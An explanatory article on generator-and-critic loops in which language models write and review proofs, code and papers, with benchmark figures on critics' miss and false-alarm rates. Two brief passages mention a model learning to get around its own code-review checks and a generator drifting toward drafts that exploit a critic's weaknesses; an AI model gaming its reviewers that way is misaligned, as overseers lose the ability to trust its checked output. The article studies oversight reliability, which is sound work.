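# Generator and critic loops for AI reasoning: how well reviewing models catch errors, and what a limit on edits per round achieves

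## What is a generator and critic loop, and how is its success measured?

In a generator and critic loop, AI models both write a piece of reasoning and check it. One model writes a draft, a second looks for errors and proposes fixes, and then a model (often the first) revises the draft. The cycle may repeat many times. The models are large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT, and the reasoning can be a mathematical proof, a research paper, a computer program or any other step-by-step argument. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, compares the basic design to one mathematician and a referee.

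Such loops matter for the oversight of AI because people cannot check everything that models now write. In October 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models. About half were unverified at release, Liu reports, and within days three had been withdrawn over a sign error and fourteen revised. The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that human attention is finite and will not keep up. They also argue that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge only when people have read, criticized and absorbed it, which an automated critic would not accomplish. Software also has too few people to review it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an automatic code reviewer at OpenAI that by October 2025 handled more than 100,000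 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. The reviewer and the code generator are the same underlying model, so the team watches for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks.

The critic began as an aid to human reviewers. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticize summaries and showed reviewers eight of the models' critiques for each summary. Some summaries contained a flaw that their human writer had planted. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without the critiques and 45% of the time with them.

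A year later, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) removed the person from the loop by having a single model write, criticize and revise its own work. Scores across seven tasks rose by about 20 percentage points on average. The exception was mathematics, where GPT-4 went from solving 92.9% of problems to 93.1% and GPT-3.5's score stayed the same. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the models' inability to tell whether a solution contained an error. The gains grew to 5% or more when an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the early literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and also found that feedback was the bottleneck.

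### One round, step by step

A small example makes the parts easier to see. The task is to count the integers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or by 3, and then to say how many are divisible by neither. The generator, meaning the model that writes the first draft, produces this:

1. There are 50 multiples of 2.
2. There are 33 multiples of 3.
3. There are 17 multiples of 6, which steps 1 and 2 both include.
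4. So 50 + 33 − 17 = 66 integers are divisible by 2 or 3.
5. So 100 − 66 = 34 integers are divisible by neither.

The method is right, since numbers that appear in both lists must be subtracted once. But 6 × 16 is 96 and 6 × 17 is 102, so there are only 16 multiples of 6, and the correct results are 67 and 33. Steps 4 and 5 are wrong only because they use the incorrect count.

The draft now goes to the critic, the model that reviews it. A good critique would be something like "Step 3 is wrong. The largest multiple of 6 up to 100 is 96, which is 6 × 16, so the count is 16. Step 4 then gives 67 and step 5 gives 33." It locates the error, gives a reason anyone can check, proposes a fix and corrects the later steps that depend on it. Madaan and colleagues wrote their prompts to get this kind of feedback, and the detail helped a little. When ChatGPT was rewriting programs to run faster, it succeeded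 on 27.5% with specific feedback, 26.0% with generic feedback and 24.8% with none.

A model called the reviser then changes the draft in response to the critique. One review and the revision that follows make up a round, after which the system either accepts the draft or sends it back to the critic. Some designs don't allow the critic to make repairs. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system for research mathematics, the critic must read the whole proof even after finding a fatal gap, then either accept the proof or write feedback that locates every material defect. It may run code to test a claim in the proof, but not to repair one.

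### Who does what, and who sees what

One model can fill all three roles. In the loop that Madaan and colleagues built, only the prompt changes between roles. The critic's prompt contains the problem and the latest draft. The reviser's prompt contains the problem and all the drafts and critiques so far, to help the model avoid repeating its mistakes. The loop stops after four rounds, or earlier if a critique indicates that nothing needs fixing. Kamoi and colleagues call this same-model correction, and they use "cross-model" for loops in which a different model criticizes or revises.

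*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent loop for open mathematical problems, in which GPT-5.5-Pro is both generator and critic. The generator keeps three files: the proof, a scratchpad of ideas and failed attempts, and the references. In each round it receives the newest critique and the current files. The critic also sees the files. By default it remembers earlier versions and its own earlier reviews, but the system wipes that memory every three rounds. When the critic accepts a proof, a second critic that has seen no earlier drafts or reviews examines it. The system returns the proof only if the second critic also accepts it and the generator has marked it as ready. Otherwise the loop continues until it runs out of rounds, money or time. For their last test run on researchers' problems, Schmitt and colleagues raised the maximum number of rounds from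 10 to 200, so the effective limit was 24 hours of running time.

That maximum is a round cap, which limits how many times review and revision may happen. An edit cap instead limits the number or size of changes the reviser may make within a single round.

In the basic algorithm of Madaan and colleagues, each revision replaces the previous draft, whether or not it is better. A more cautious loop adds an acceptance test that a revision must pass before it replaces the current draft. If the revision fails, the system goes back to the last accepted draft, a step known as rollback.

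### Measuring the critic and the reviser

A critic's miss rate is the share of flawed drafts that it accepts. If the critic approves the divisibility draft, it has missed an error. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct drafts that the critic rejects. If the draft had been correct throughout, with 16, 67 and 33 in the right places, and the critic had rejected it because it counted 34 multiples of 3, that would be a false alarm.

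The reviser needs its own measures. A repair is a revision that makes a wrong draft correct. In the example, this takes three changes, so a revision that corrects step 3 but leaves the 66 and the 34 unchanged is not a repair. A regression is a revision that makes a correct draft, or a correct part of a draft, wrong.

These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose the critic misses the error in step 3 and wrongly flags step 2, giving 34 as the correct value. The reviser makes the change and gets 50 + 34 − 17 = 67, which leaves 33. Both final answers are now correct, but the argument has two false steps instead of one. A study that grades final answers would record an improvement, one that grades the reasoning would record a decline, and one that grades the critic on rejecting flawed drafts would record a success.

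Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, encountered this last problem. One strict prompt brought the miss rate close to zero for most of the models they tested, but a model that rejected nearly every proof without understanding any would have scored just as well. In a further experiment, they therefore counted a catch only when the error the critic reported matched one annotated beforehand. Saunders and colleagues had already separated judging whether an answer has a flaw from describing the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities narrowed as models grew, which suggests that a model may detect a flaw without being able to describe it.

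A miss rate can sometimes be estimated from published figures that don't state it. In tests by Madaan and colleagues, ChatGPT's first drafts solved 74.8% of the mathematics problems, so about 25% of the drafts were wrong. Its feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. If both figures cover the same drafts, ChatGPT missed at least three-quarters of its own errors, even if the other 6% of reviews were all of wrong drafts.

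Researchers use "false positive" in two opposite senses. In the first, a positive result means that the critic found an error, so a false positive is a false alarm. Naik and colleagues use the term this way, as does *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI agents in economic theory. In the second, a positive result means that the critic judged the work correct, so a false positive is a flawed draft that the critic accepted. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) define it this way in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, and Schmitt and colleagues use it for a case where their critic accepted a wrong solution. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) applies the term to solutions that a lenient checker passed although they left out an important step.

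| Event | Naik and colleagues; *Theorist Toolbox* | Lu and colleagues; *Not All Proofs Are Equal* |
|---|---|---|
| Critic accepts a flawed draft (miss) | false negative | false positive |
| Critic rejects a sound draft (false alarm) | false positive | false negative |

"Precision" also means different things in different papers. Trębacz and colleagues use it to describe how many of the reported problems are real, while Lu and colleagues use it for the share of accepted solutions that are correct.

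What counts as "sound" or "flawed" depends on the standard used. Naik and colleagues counted a competition proof from two of their three collections as sound only if human graders had given it 7 points out of 7, and ran a second analysis in which 6 was enough. Identifying false alarms also takes judgment. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) includes an audit of 50 apparent false alarms, with four possible findings: the critic was wrong, the objection was defensible because the step was under-justified, the case was unclear, or the label was mistaken and the critic had found a true error. In the divisibility draft, some readers might find it defensible to object that step 4 never explains why the 17 is subtracted, while others might find it pedantic.

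A critic can usually lower either its rate of missed errors or its rate of false alarms by letting the other rise. In 2024, OpenAI found that it could make CriticGPT, a model trained to help people find bugs in code, search more aggressively, but the model would then invent more problems. Which mistake is worse depends on the job. Trębacz and colleagues chose to let their deployed reviewer miss somewhat more errors because programmers stop reading a tool that keeps raising false alarms. For the automatic checks used in training a model, they prefer more false alarms and fewer missed errors.

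Many papers combine the miss rate and the false-alarm rate into one number, balanced accuracy, which is 100% minus the average of the two. A critic that accepts everything scores 50%. But a critic with a 30% miss rate and no false alarms scores 85%, and so does one with no misses and a 30% false-alarm rate, even though only the first lets errors through.

### From error rates to accepted drafts

People who use a loop mostly want to know how far to trust a draft that the critic has accepted. That depends on the two error rates and also on what share of the drafts were sound to begin with.

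Take 100 drafts, of which 30 are sound, and a critic with a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The critic accepts 27 of the 30 sound drafts. It also accepts 14 of the 70 flawed ones. That makes 41 accepted drafts, and 14 of them, about a third, are flawed, even though this critic catches four flawed drafts in five. In general, if *s* is the share of sound drafts, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the flawed share of the accepted drafts is

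$$\frac{(1-s)\,m}{(1-s)\,m + s\,(1-f)}$$

If a better generator gets 80 drafts in 100 right, the same critic accepts 72 sound drafts and 4 flawed ones, so only about 5% of the drafts it accepts are flawed. On problems so hard that 5 drafts in 100 are sound, about 81% of the drafts it accepts are flawed. So a critic that looks dependable on routine exercises can be nearly useless for certifying answers to open research problems, even though its error rates are the same.

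Lu and colleagues used this arithmetic to define "verifier gain", which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the first case above, it is 66% minus 30%, or 36 points. They tested the measure on 144 pairings of generator and critic. In each pairing, the generator produced new answers until the critic accepted one, up to ten attempts. The gain predicted the actual improvement, and predicted it better at ten attempts than at three.

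In a loop, however, the reviser edits the rejected drafts instead of drawing new answers. Of the 59 rejected drafts, 56 are flawed and the reviser might repair them, but 3 are sound and it might spoil them. The 14 flawed drafts that the critic accepted are not revised. The calculation also treats each draft as independent, whereas a generator that has read the critic's earlier objections can drift towards drafts that exploit the critic's weaknesses. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) warns that a critic which is reliable on isolated drafts can therefore accumulate false acceptances when a loop uses it repeatedly.

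## How often does a reviewing model catch errors in mathematical proofs?

When Naik and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on a collection of competition problems, it missed 5% of the flawed proofs. When Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested it on university-level proofs for their benchmark *AdvancedMathBench*, it missed 35% of the flawed proofs and rejected a third of the sound ones. The catch rate therefore depends heavily on which proofs the critic reads. It also depends on what the prompt tells the critic to do and whether a rejection for the wrong reason counts as a catch. Programs can mechanically check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean, but most proofs, including all those in these tests, are still written in ordinary mathematical prose.

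The early benchmarks used easier problems. *ProcessBench* (2024) asked models to find the first wrong step in a worked solution, and Naik and colleagues describe most of the reasoning in it as elementary. *Hard2Verify* (2025) kept the step-by-step labels but used open-ended problems that were hard for the best models of the time. Most of the 2026 work asks models to judge a whole proof.

### Competition proofs

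Naik and colleagues compared two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller ones that anyone can download, two from the GPT-OSS family and two from Qwen3.5. Without a reference solution, the models judged three collections of Olympiad proofs that other models had written and human experts had graded. Averaged over the collections and three grading prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

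Nearly all of the gap between small and frontier models came from missed errors. The small models' miss rates were on average 13.3 percentage points higher, while the false-alarm rates differed by 1.1 points. Replacing a frontier critic with a small one should therefore let more flawed proofs through but produce about as many false alarms.

The small models were also less consistent. Naik and colleagues asked each model each question three times and counted how often all three verdicts agreed. Some small models scored up to 25 points below the frontier models. On one collection, Qwen3.5-35B gave three matching verdicts for only 76.8% of the proofs. If a loop shows such a critic the same flawed draft again, the critic may accept it by chance.

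### How the prompt shifts the balance

The strict GIMO prompt, which has the critic evaluate the proof step by step, brought most models' miss rates close to zero but lowered balanced accuracy more than either of the other prompts did. GPT-5.2 lost the most, 27.3 points. Balanced accuracy is 100% minus the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, so the sum of GPT-5.2's two rates rose by 54.6 points. If its miss rate under GIMO was close to zero, it rejected more than half of the sound proofs. Naik and colleagues suspect that a critic working step by step objects to local inconsistencies that the overall structure of the proof resolves.

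To test whether critics report the real error, they took 140 flawed proofs and had GPT-5 Mini describe the error in each, using the correct solution and the grading rubric. They checked 15 of these descriptions themselves. Then they had an AI coding agent search for prompts that would lead GPT-OSS-120B to report the same error. The search produced 12 prompts, including one to look for a counterexample to every lemma the proof states and another to try repairing the proof and reject it if it needed repairs. For 137 of the 140 proofs, at least one of the 12 prompts led the model to the right error. No single prompt came close. With the strictest, which was to presume the proof wrong until absolutely convinced otherwise, the model found the right error in 108.

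So a small model can find most of these errors, but the 12 prompts behind the 137 figure don't combine into a usable critic. Rejecting a proof whenever any of them objects would also reject many sound proofs. If each prompt raised a false alarm on 10% of sound proofs, independently of the others, 72% of sound proofs would be rejected. The real prompts' false alarms overlap, which lowers that figure, but individual prompts had false-alarm rates as high as 37.3%.

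Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search for prompts and a voting rule that gave good balanced accuracy. The resulting method calls the model 12 times and accepts a proof if the model judges it correct in at least 8 of those calls. With this method, GPT-OSS-120B had a miss rate of 14% and a false-alarm rate of 14% on IMO-GradingBench, a collection of 1,000 graded proofs. GPT-5.2's 5% miss rate is from the same collection, but its false-alarm rate was higher than 14%. Some of the 1,000 proofs were used to tune the method, which makes its results there look better than they should, but it also helped on the other two collections and with models not used in the tuning. Running one good prompt 12 times did not work as well, nor did merging all the instructions into a single long prompt.

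A voting rule can shift the balance without any change of prompt. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three cheap models grade the same 1,000 proofs, counting 6 points out of 7 as a pass. His precision and recall figures convert to the following error rates:

| Rule for accepting a proof | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B accepts | 28% | 5% |
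| GPT-OSS-120B accepts | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepts | 10% | 19% |
| At least two of the three accept | 16% | 9% |
| All three accept | 7% | 22% |

Requiring a unanimous vote to accept a proof, rather than a majority, cuts missed errors by more than half but more than doubles false alarms. Overall agreement with the human graders is about the same under both rules.

In Grayzel's tests, the critics also had a correct solution to compare with. On a sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human verdict 87.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 85.5% of the time. The difference was well within the margin of error, but Claude cost about a hundred times as much per proof. Claude did not show the advantage that Naik and colleagues found for frontier models. Grayzel attributes this to the reference solution, which leaves the critic with less to work out. This method is useful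 for marking exams or scoring benchmarks, but a loop used to prove something new has no reference solution.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, measured the effect of the reference more directly. They planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions, which experts graded from 0 to 7. They scored agreement between graders on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and large disagreements count for more than small ones. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, the models they first tested stayed below 0.70, and without those materials the best reached 0.53. A few small models did worse with the materials because they could not follow the reference solution and made up content instead. Kimi-K2.5 over-graded especially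 heavily, by about two points on average even with the marking scheme. Agreement scores can't be converted into a miss rate, but over-grading like this lets flawed proofs pass.

### University-level proofs

Kong and colleagues built a test of critics with 888 proofs, which language models wrote for problems from undergraduate courses, doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a student contest. Experts with doctoral-level training read each proof in full and separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation. The critic sees only the problem and the proof, and must give a verdict and explain it.

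A different model, gpt-oss-120b, then compares each explanation with the experts' analysis. This is easier than reviewing the proof because the model is given the answer. Its assessments matched those of human experts in 96.7% of cases. The last column of the table counts a flawed proof as caught only if the critic's explanation also passed this comparison.

| Critic | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason |
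|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 26.7% | 21.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.1% | 17.5% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 33.1% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.8% | 8.5% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 4.8% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 35.0% |

Several of these critics accept far too many flawed proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 almost never rejects a sound proof, but it accepts more than 60% of flawed ones.

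Kong and colleagues rank the critics by balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. Balanced F1 penalizes a critic that does well on only one of these more than balanced accuracy does, so a critic that accepts everything scores 0 instead of 50. GPT-5.5 leads with 76.0 when only the verdict counts. If the reason must also be right, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores highest at 65.1, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 64.9. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, address the same imbalance by fixing the false-alarm rate at a low level, such as 5%, and comparing how many flawed proofs each critic rejects at that level.

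These error rates are probably higher than a typical user would see. Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which repeated checks by one model had disagreed, and discarded those that were easy to judge. That selection may explain part of the rise in GPT-5.2's miss rate from 5% to 35%, as may the harder mathematics and the differences in prompts and in standards for a sound proof. Still, a low miss rate on Olympiad proofs is weak evidence of how well a critic will do elsewhere.

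Of the 95 sound proofs that GPT-5.5 rejected in the team's error analysis, it rejected 94 because it was too strict, treating a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. The 112 flawed proofs that it accepted mostly contained unjustified leaps, false claims or incomplete arguments. GPT-5.5 overlooks many such errors in proofs by others, although it makes relatively few in its own.

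Skill at writing proofs carries over only partly to reviewing them. Kong and colleagues used the same 31 doctoral-level problems to test models on both tasks. Models that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting flawed ones (rank correlation 0.78), but the correlation with overall reviewing skill was only 0.21, because some strong writers rejected too many sound proofs. GPT-5.5 wrote the most correct proofs on these problems but rejected 47% of the sound proofs it reviewed.

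### A right verdict for the wrong reason

A system that only picks the best of several drafts needs just a verdict on each, but a reviser works from the critique itself. In the divisibility example, the critic that wrongly flagged step 2 was right to reject the draft, but its critique led the reviser to replace a correct count with a wrong one and leave the real error in step 3. Nie and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models often can't find errors that they can correct once told where they are. The correct location of an error may therefore be the most useful thing a critic can supply.

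Figures from Kong and colleagues can be used to estimate how often a reviser would get a correct critique. Given 100 flawed proofs and 100 sound ones, GPT-5.5 would reject 73 of the flawed proofs, 55 of them for the right reason, and 21 of the sound ones. The reviser would receive 94 critiques, of which 55, or 58%, would be correct. Claude Opus 4.8 would reject about 38 flawed proofs, 35 of them for the right reason, and about 4 sound ones. Its reviser would receive only 42 critiques, but 84% of them would be correct.

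This reverses the order of the two critics in the balanced F1 ranking. GPT-5.5 gives the reviser 20 more chances than Claude does to fix a real error, but it also produces about 39 wrong or inadequate critiques, compared with about 7 from Claude. Some of those 39 would be incomplete rather than misleading, because the comparison also checks how well the critic covered the errors. Which critic works better in a loop depends on how well the reviser filters out bad critiques, which none of these benchmarks measures.

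*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap by asking critics for the first faulty step. It used 350 Olympiad-style proofs and 200 university-level ones, all written by the older model GPT-4o and labeled by experts. On the Olympiad set, GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict for 88.3% of the proofs, but only 72.3% when it also had to locate the error in flawed proofs. It correctly rejected the 56 proofs that make up the difference but pointed to the wrong step. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 71.1% and 48.0%. The paper's own system, which breaks each proof into small inferences and checks some of them in Lean, raised GPT-5.4's scores to 93.7% and 81.4%.

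Labels that mark only the first wrong step may make critics look worse than they are. Kong and colleagues decided against them because model-written proofs often contain a trivial slip before the error that invalidates the argument. A critic that skips the slip and reports the fatal error is more useful, but can be scored as wrong. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by defining the first error as the earliest step that makes the proof unreliable, but a critic that reports a genuine later error still counts as wrong on location.

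Critics may also reach better verdicts if their training rewards good explanations as well as correct verdicts. Kong and colleagues trained a small model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, both ways. When the training rewarded only correct verdicts, the model missed 32.7% of flawed proofs. When it also rewarded explanations that matched the experts', the model missed 27.9%, and its false-alarm rate stayed at about 34%. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is a few proofs at most.

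### Research-level proofs

Samples of research-level proofs are tiny. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) used 21 AI-written proofs from FirstProof, a challenge made up of research problems. Experts had found 10 invalid and 11 valid. Sun counted a rejection as correct only if the critic also identified a faulty step.

His critic, built on GPT-5.4, splits the proof into steps and tries to write out each one in full. For every step, it lists what the argument takes from earlier in the proof, what it takes from the literature and what is routine background. Any result from the literature needs a proof or a precise source. The critic may call a step flawed only if it can point to a specific false statement or invalid inference, and it must re-examine that objection before rejecting the proof. It accepts the proof only when it has verified every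 step, and rejects it after five attempts in a row without progress. Because the critic rejects proofs it can't verify, it should miss fewer errors but raise more false alarms.

| Critic | Invalid proofs accepted, of 10 | Valid proofs rejected, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| GPT-5.4 in the Codex agent, whole proof, strict prompt | 2 | 3.67 |
| The same agent, sentence by sentence | 1 | 2 |
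| Sun's step-level critic | 0 | 3 |

The figures are averages over three runs. Sun's critic caught all ten invalid proofs, but ten is too few to establish a miss rate near zero. A critic that misses a quarter of flawed proofs would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. The results also don't show that the elaborate bookkeeping is what helps. Simply reading the proof one sentence at a time gave the same total of 18 correct judgments out of 21, with one more miss and one fewer false alarm.

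Two of the three false alarms were arguably fair objections. Both concerned proofs of the same problem, and those proofs divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The problem's stated conditions allow those entries to be zero, but specialists assume by convention that they are positive. The critic applied the conditions literally, without the convention.

The wording of the prompt mattered here too. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when Sun asked it to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps, instead of asking whether the proof was correct. Sun doesn't conclude that one simple prompt beats his method, because the FirstProof problems and discussions of them are public and Gemini may have learned from them in training. He discarded runs of his own critic whose logs showed contact with that material, but logs don't show what a model learned in training, so results on any public set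 of proofs are open to the same doubt.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MathCoPilot*, ran an even smaller test with two theorems about the numerical solution of differential equations. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 a polished but deliberately flawed proof of each. Both models rejected both proofs and named the decisive flaw in each. The test included no sound proofs, but the result still has some value despite the small sample, because a critic that simply rejects everything could not have named the flaws.

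### Newer models

GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than any critic in the tests above. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) used it to grade proofs, and a panel of International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) medalists agreed with its verdict on whether the proof solved the problem in 48 of 50 cases. This doesn't establish the model's miss rate, which also depends on how many of the 50 proofs were flawed. If both disagreements were missed errors, the miss rate would be 8% with 25 flawed proofs and 40% with five.

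Checking only the proofs a critic has accepted leaves a similar gap. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, each proof needs approval from at least two of three separate GPT-5.5 calls. One of the benchmark's creators read 10 accepted proofs and found all of them correct. This supports trusting accepted proofs from that generator, but it doesn't show what share of flawed proofs the voters miss, because it doesn't reveal how many flawed proofs they reviewed.

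The model judges in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) were more lenient than the official graders at the 2026 IMO. The system earned 30 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal, but the official graders gave only one point each to its proofs of Problems 3 and 6, which its own judges had credited. A separate jury of models had made the same mistake. Because a system like this submits only what its own judges approve, the errors that reach human graders are those its judges missed, and other models may well miss them too.

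## How often does it catch errors in research papers and other long arguments?

A research paper can contain several errors, in its proofs, tables, citations or descriptions of the results. Studies of paper review therefore usually count how many known errors a critic finds, instead of asking for one verdict on the whole paper. In three such studies from 2026, the best critics found about 70% to 80% of the errors. But in the largest study, the best critic missed at least one error in more than half of the papers. Two of the studies also did not check how many of the critics' other objections were false.

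### Errors that authors later corrected

When mathematicians find a mistake in a preprint, they often post a corrected version. The K2 Team (2026) used such corrections to build MathErrataBench, a benchmark described in *K2-Horizon*, its report on a family of open language models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The benchmark consists of the uncorrected versions of 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, the study of methods for computing approximate solutions. The team used the mathematicians' own corrections to find most of the 717 known issues. An issue must be a claim, definition or step that is false, ill-defined, incomplete or unsupported for a reason visible in the paper. Typos and routine omitted algebra don't count.

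Each critic reads the full source of a paper once and returns a list of issues, each with its location, kind, severity and an explanation. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then decides which of the known issues the list covers. The table gives results for eight of the 11 models.

| Critic | Known issues found (of 717) | Serious issues found (of 47) | Papers with every known issue found (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
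| GPT-6 Astra | 77.4% | 95.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 83.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.8% | 80.9% | 24.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.9% | 78.7% | 16.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.5% | 89.4% | 17.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 48.8% | 68.1% | 17.0% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 35.7% | 55.3% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21.6% | 53.2% | 6.0% |

GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the known issues, but it found every known issue in only 92 papers (46%). Most of this gap arises because the papers have several known issues each, 3.6 on average. A critic that finds each issue with a probability of 77.4%, independently of the others, will find all of three issues 46% of the time and all of ten issues 8% of the time. A long argument with many errors will therefore rarely be free of them after one review, even if the reviser fixes everything the critic reports.

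Most of the issues that the critics miss are easy to repair. The team called an issue minor if a short, routine, local change would resolve it, and serious if a full repair would need an essentially new proof or a major weakening of the result, or if no repair is known. Astra found 45 of the 47 serious issues. All 11 models missed the same 72 issues, of which 57 were minor, 14 moderate and one serious.

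The serious issue that they all missed was in the prose. Authors sometimes claim more in the text than their mathematics supports. In one preprint, the text says that shrinking a certain parameter makes a method converge faster than linearly, but the analysis proves only a linear rate for each fixed value. The average model found 35% of these overclaims, compared with 50% of the issues in formal results such as theorems and their proofs. It also found only 36% of the faulty algorithms. Astra did almost as well on prose (74.0%) as on formal results (78.6%), but GPT-5.6 Sol found only 36.6% of the issues in prose and 60.1% of those in formal results. Checking the proofs in Lean would not catch the overclaims, because the theorems can be correct.

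A reviewer can also find an issue but describe it incorrectly. Astra gave the right severity, the right kind of target and, for formal results, the right theorem or lemma for only 42.0% of the known issues. It did so for every known issue in just 12% of the papers. A reviser that relies on those labels could rewrite a sound theorem to fix a minor error, or edit one sentence when the whole proof needs to be replaced.

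### Errors that researchers planted

Other researchers plant the errors themselves. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put ten errors into each of ten psychology papers, drawing on a list of 62 categories that included statistical mistakes, unsupported causal claims and poor measurement. He altered some passages and deleted others, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main outcome. He ran the papers through general-purpose models and two commercial review tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, and used a language model to match their comments to the planted errors.

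| System | Errors caught, of 100 | Findings raised | Findings per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | 7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | 5.3 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
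| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | 5.6 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

The general-purpose models together caught 91 errors, and adding the two commercial tools raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times did not find more errors, so the gain came from combining different systems. Combining them also leaves a lot to read. The nine general-purpose entries in the table produced about 3,200 findings on ten papers, although many must be duplicates.

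All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. Litvak had removed two things from one paper, the statement on pre-registration, in which researchers commit to their analysis in advance, and the assurance that the paper reported all measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask for both, because without them the researchers might have picked whichever analysis gave a significant result. A proof can have the same kind of gap, such as a case it never covers.

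*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 reviewing systems on planted errors of different types and subtlety. The researchers took 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all newer than the models' training data, and made three altered copies of each. A copy normally contained four planted errors: a misrepresented citation, a wrong number, a mathematical mistake and a general issue such as a contradiction between sections. Each type was subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. A subtle mathematical error might be a flipped sign on a minor term, and a blatant one might be an equation whose units don't match. The copies contained 357 planted errors in all.

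The systems' average detection rates, leaving out two small specialized models that found almost nothing, were as follows.

| Error type | Astrophysics: subtle | Clear | Blatant | Machine learning: subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9% | 13% | 24% | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Numbers | 54% | 59% | 72% | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematics | 47% | 40% | 59% | 55% | 59% | 64% |
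| General issues | 54% | 41% | 69% | 71% | 45% | 81% |

Blatant errors were the easiest to catch in every row, but clear errors were sometimes harder to catch than subtle ones. Among general issues, the subtle errors were mostly typos and similar slips, which models spot easily. The clear errors included contradictions between methods and results, and references to evidence that appears nowhere in the paper. The critic has to compare distant passages to find these, so they can be harder to catch than typos even though they do more damage to the argument.

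The choice of model and prompt made an even larger difference. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt to request a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions of nearly 6,000 words raised Gemini's rate to 37.3% but barely changed GPT-5.5's. On the machine-learning papers, the same instructions raised GPT-5.5's rate from 63.9% to 81.1%, the highest in the study.

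The team's own system, Skepthical, found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 76.7% in machine learning papers. It combines models from three companies, checks equations with computer algebra and numbers with code, and downloads cited papers to compare them with the claims. Downloading the papers helped most in astrophysics, where Skepthical caught 46.7% of the citation errors and no other system caught more than 26.7%. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, could have downloaded cited papers from the same archive but never did. In machine learning, some models did as well as Skepthical on citations without reading the sources, apparently by relying on what they had learned in training.

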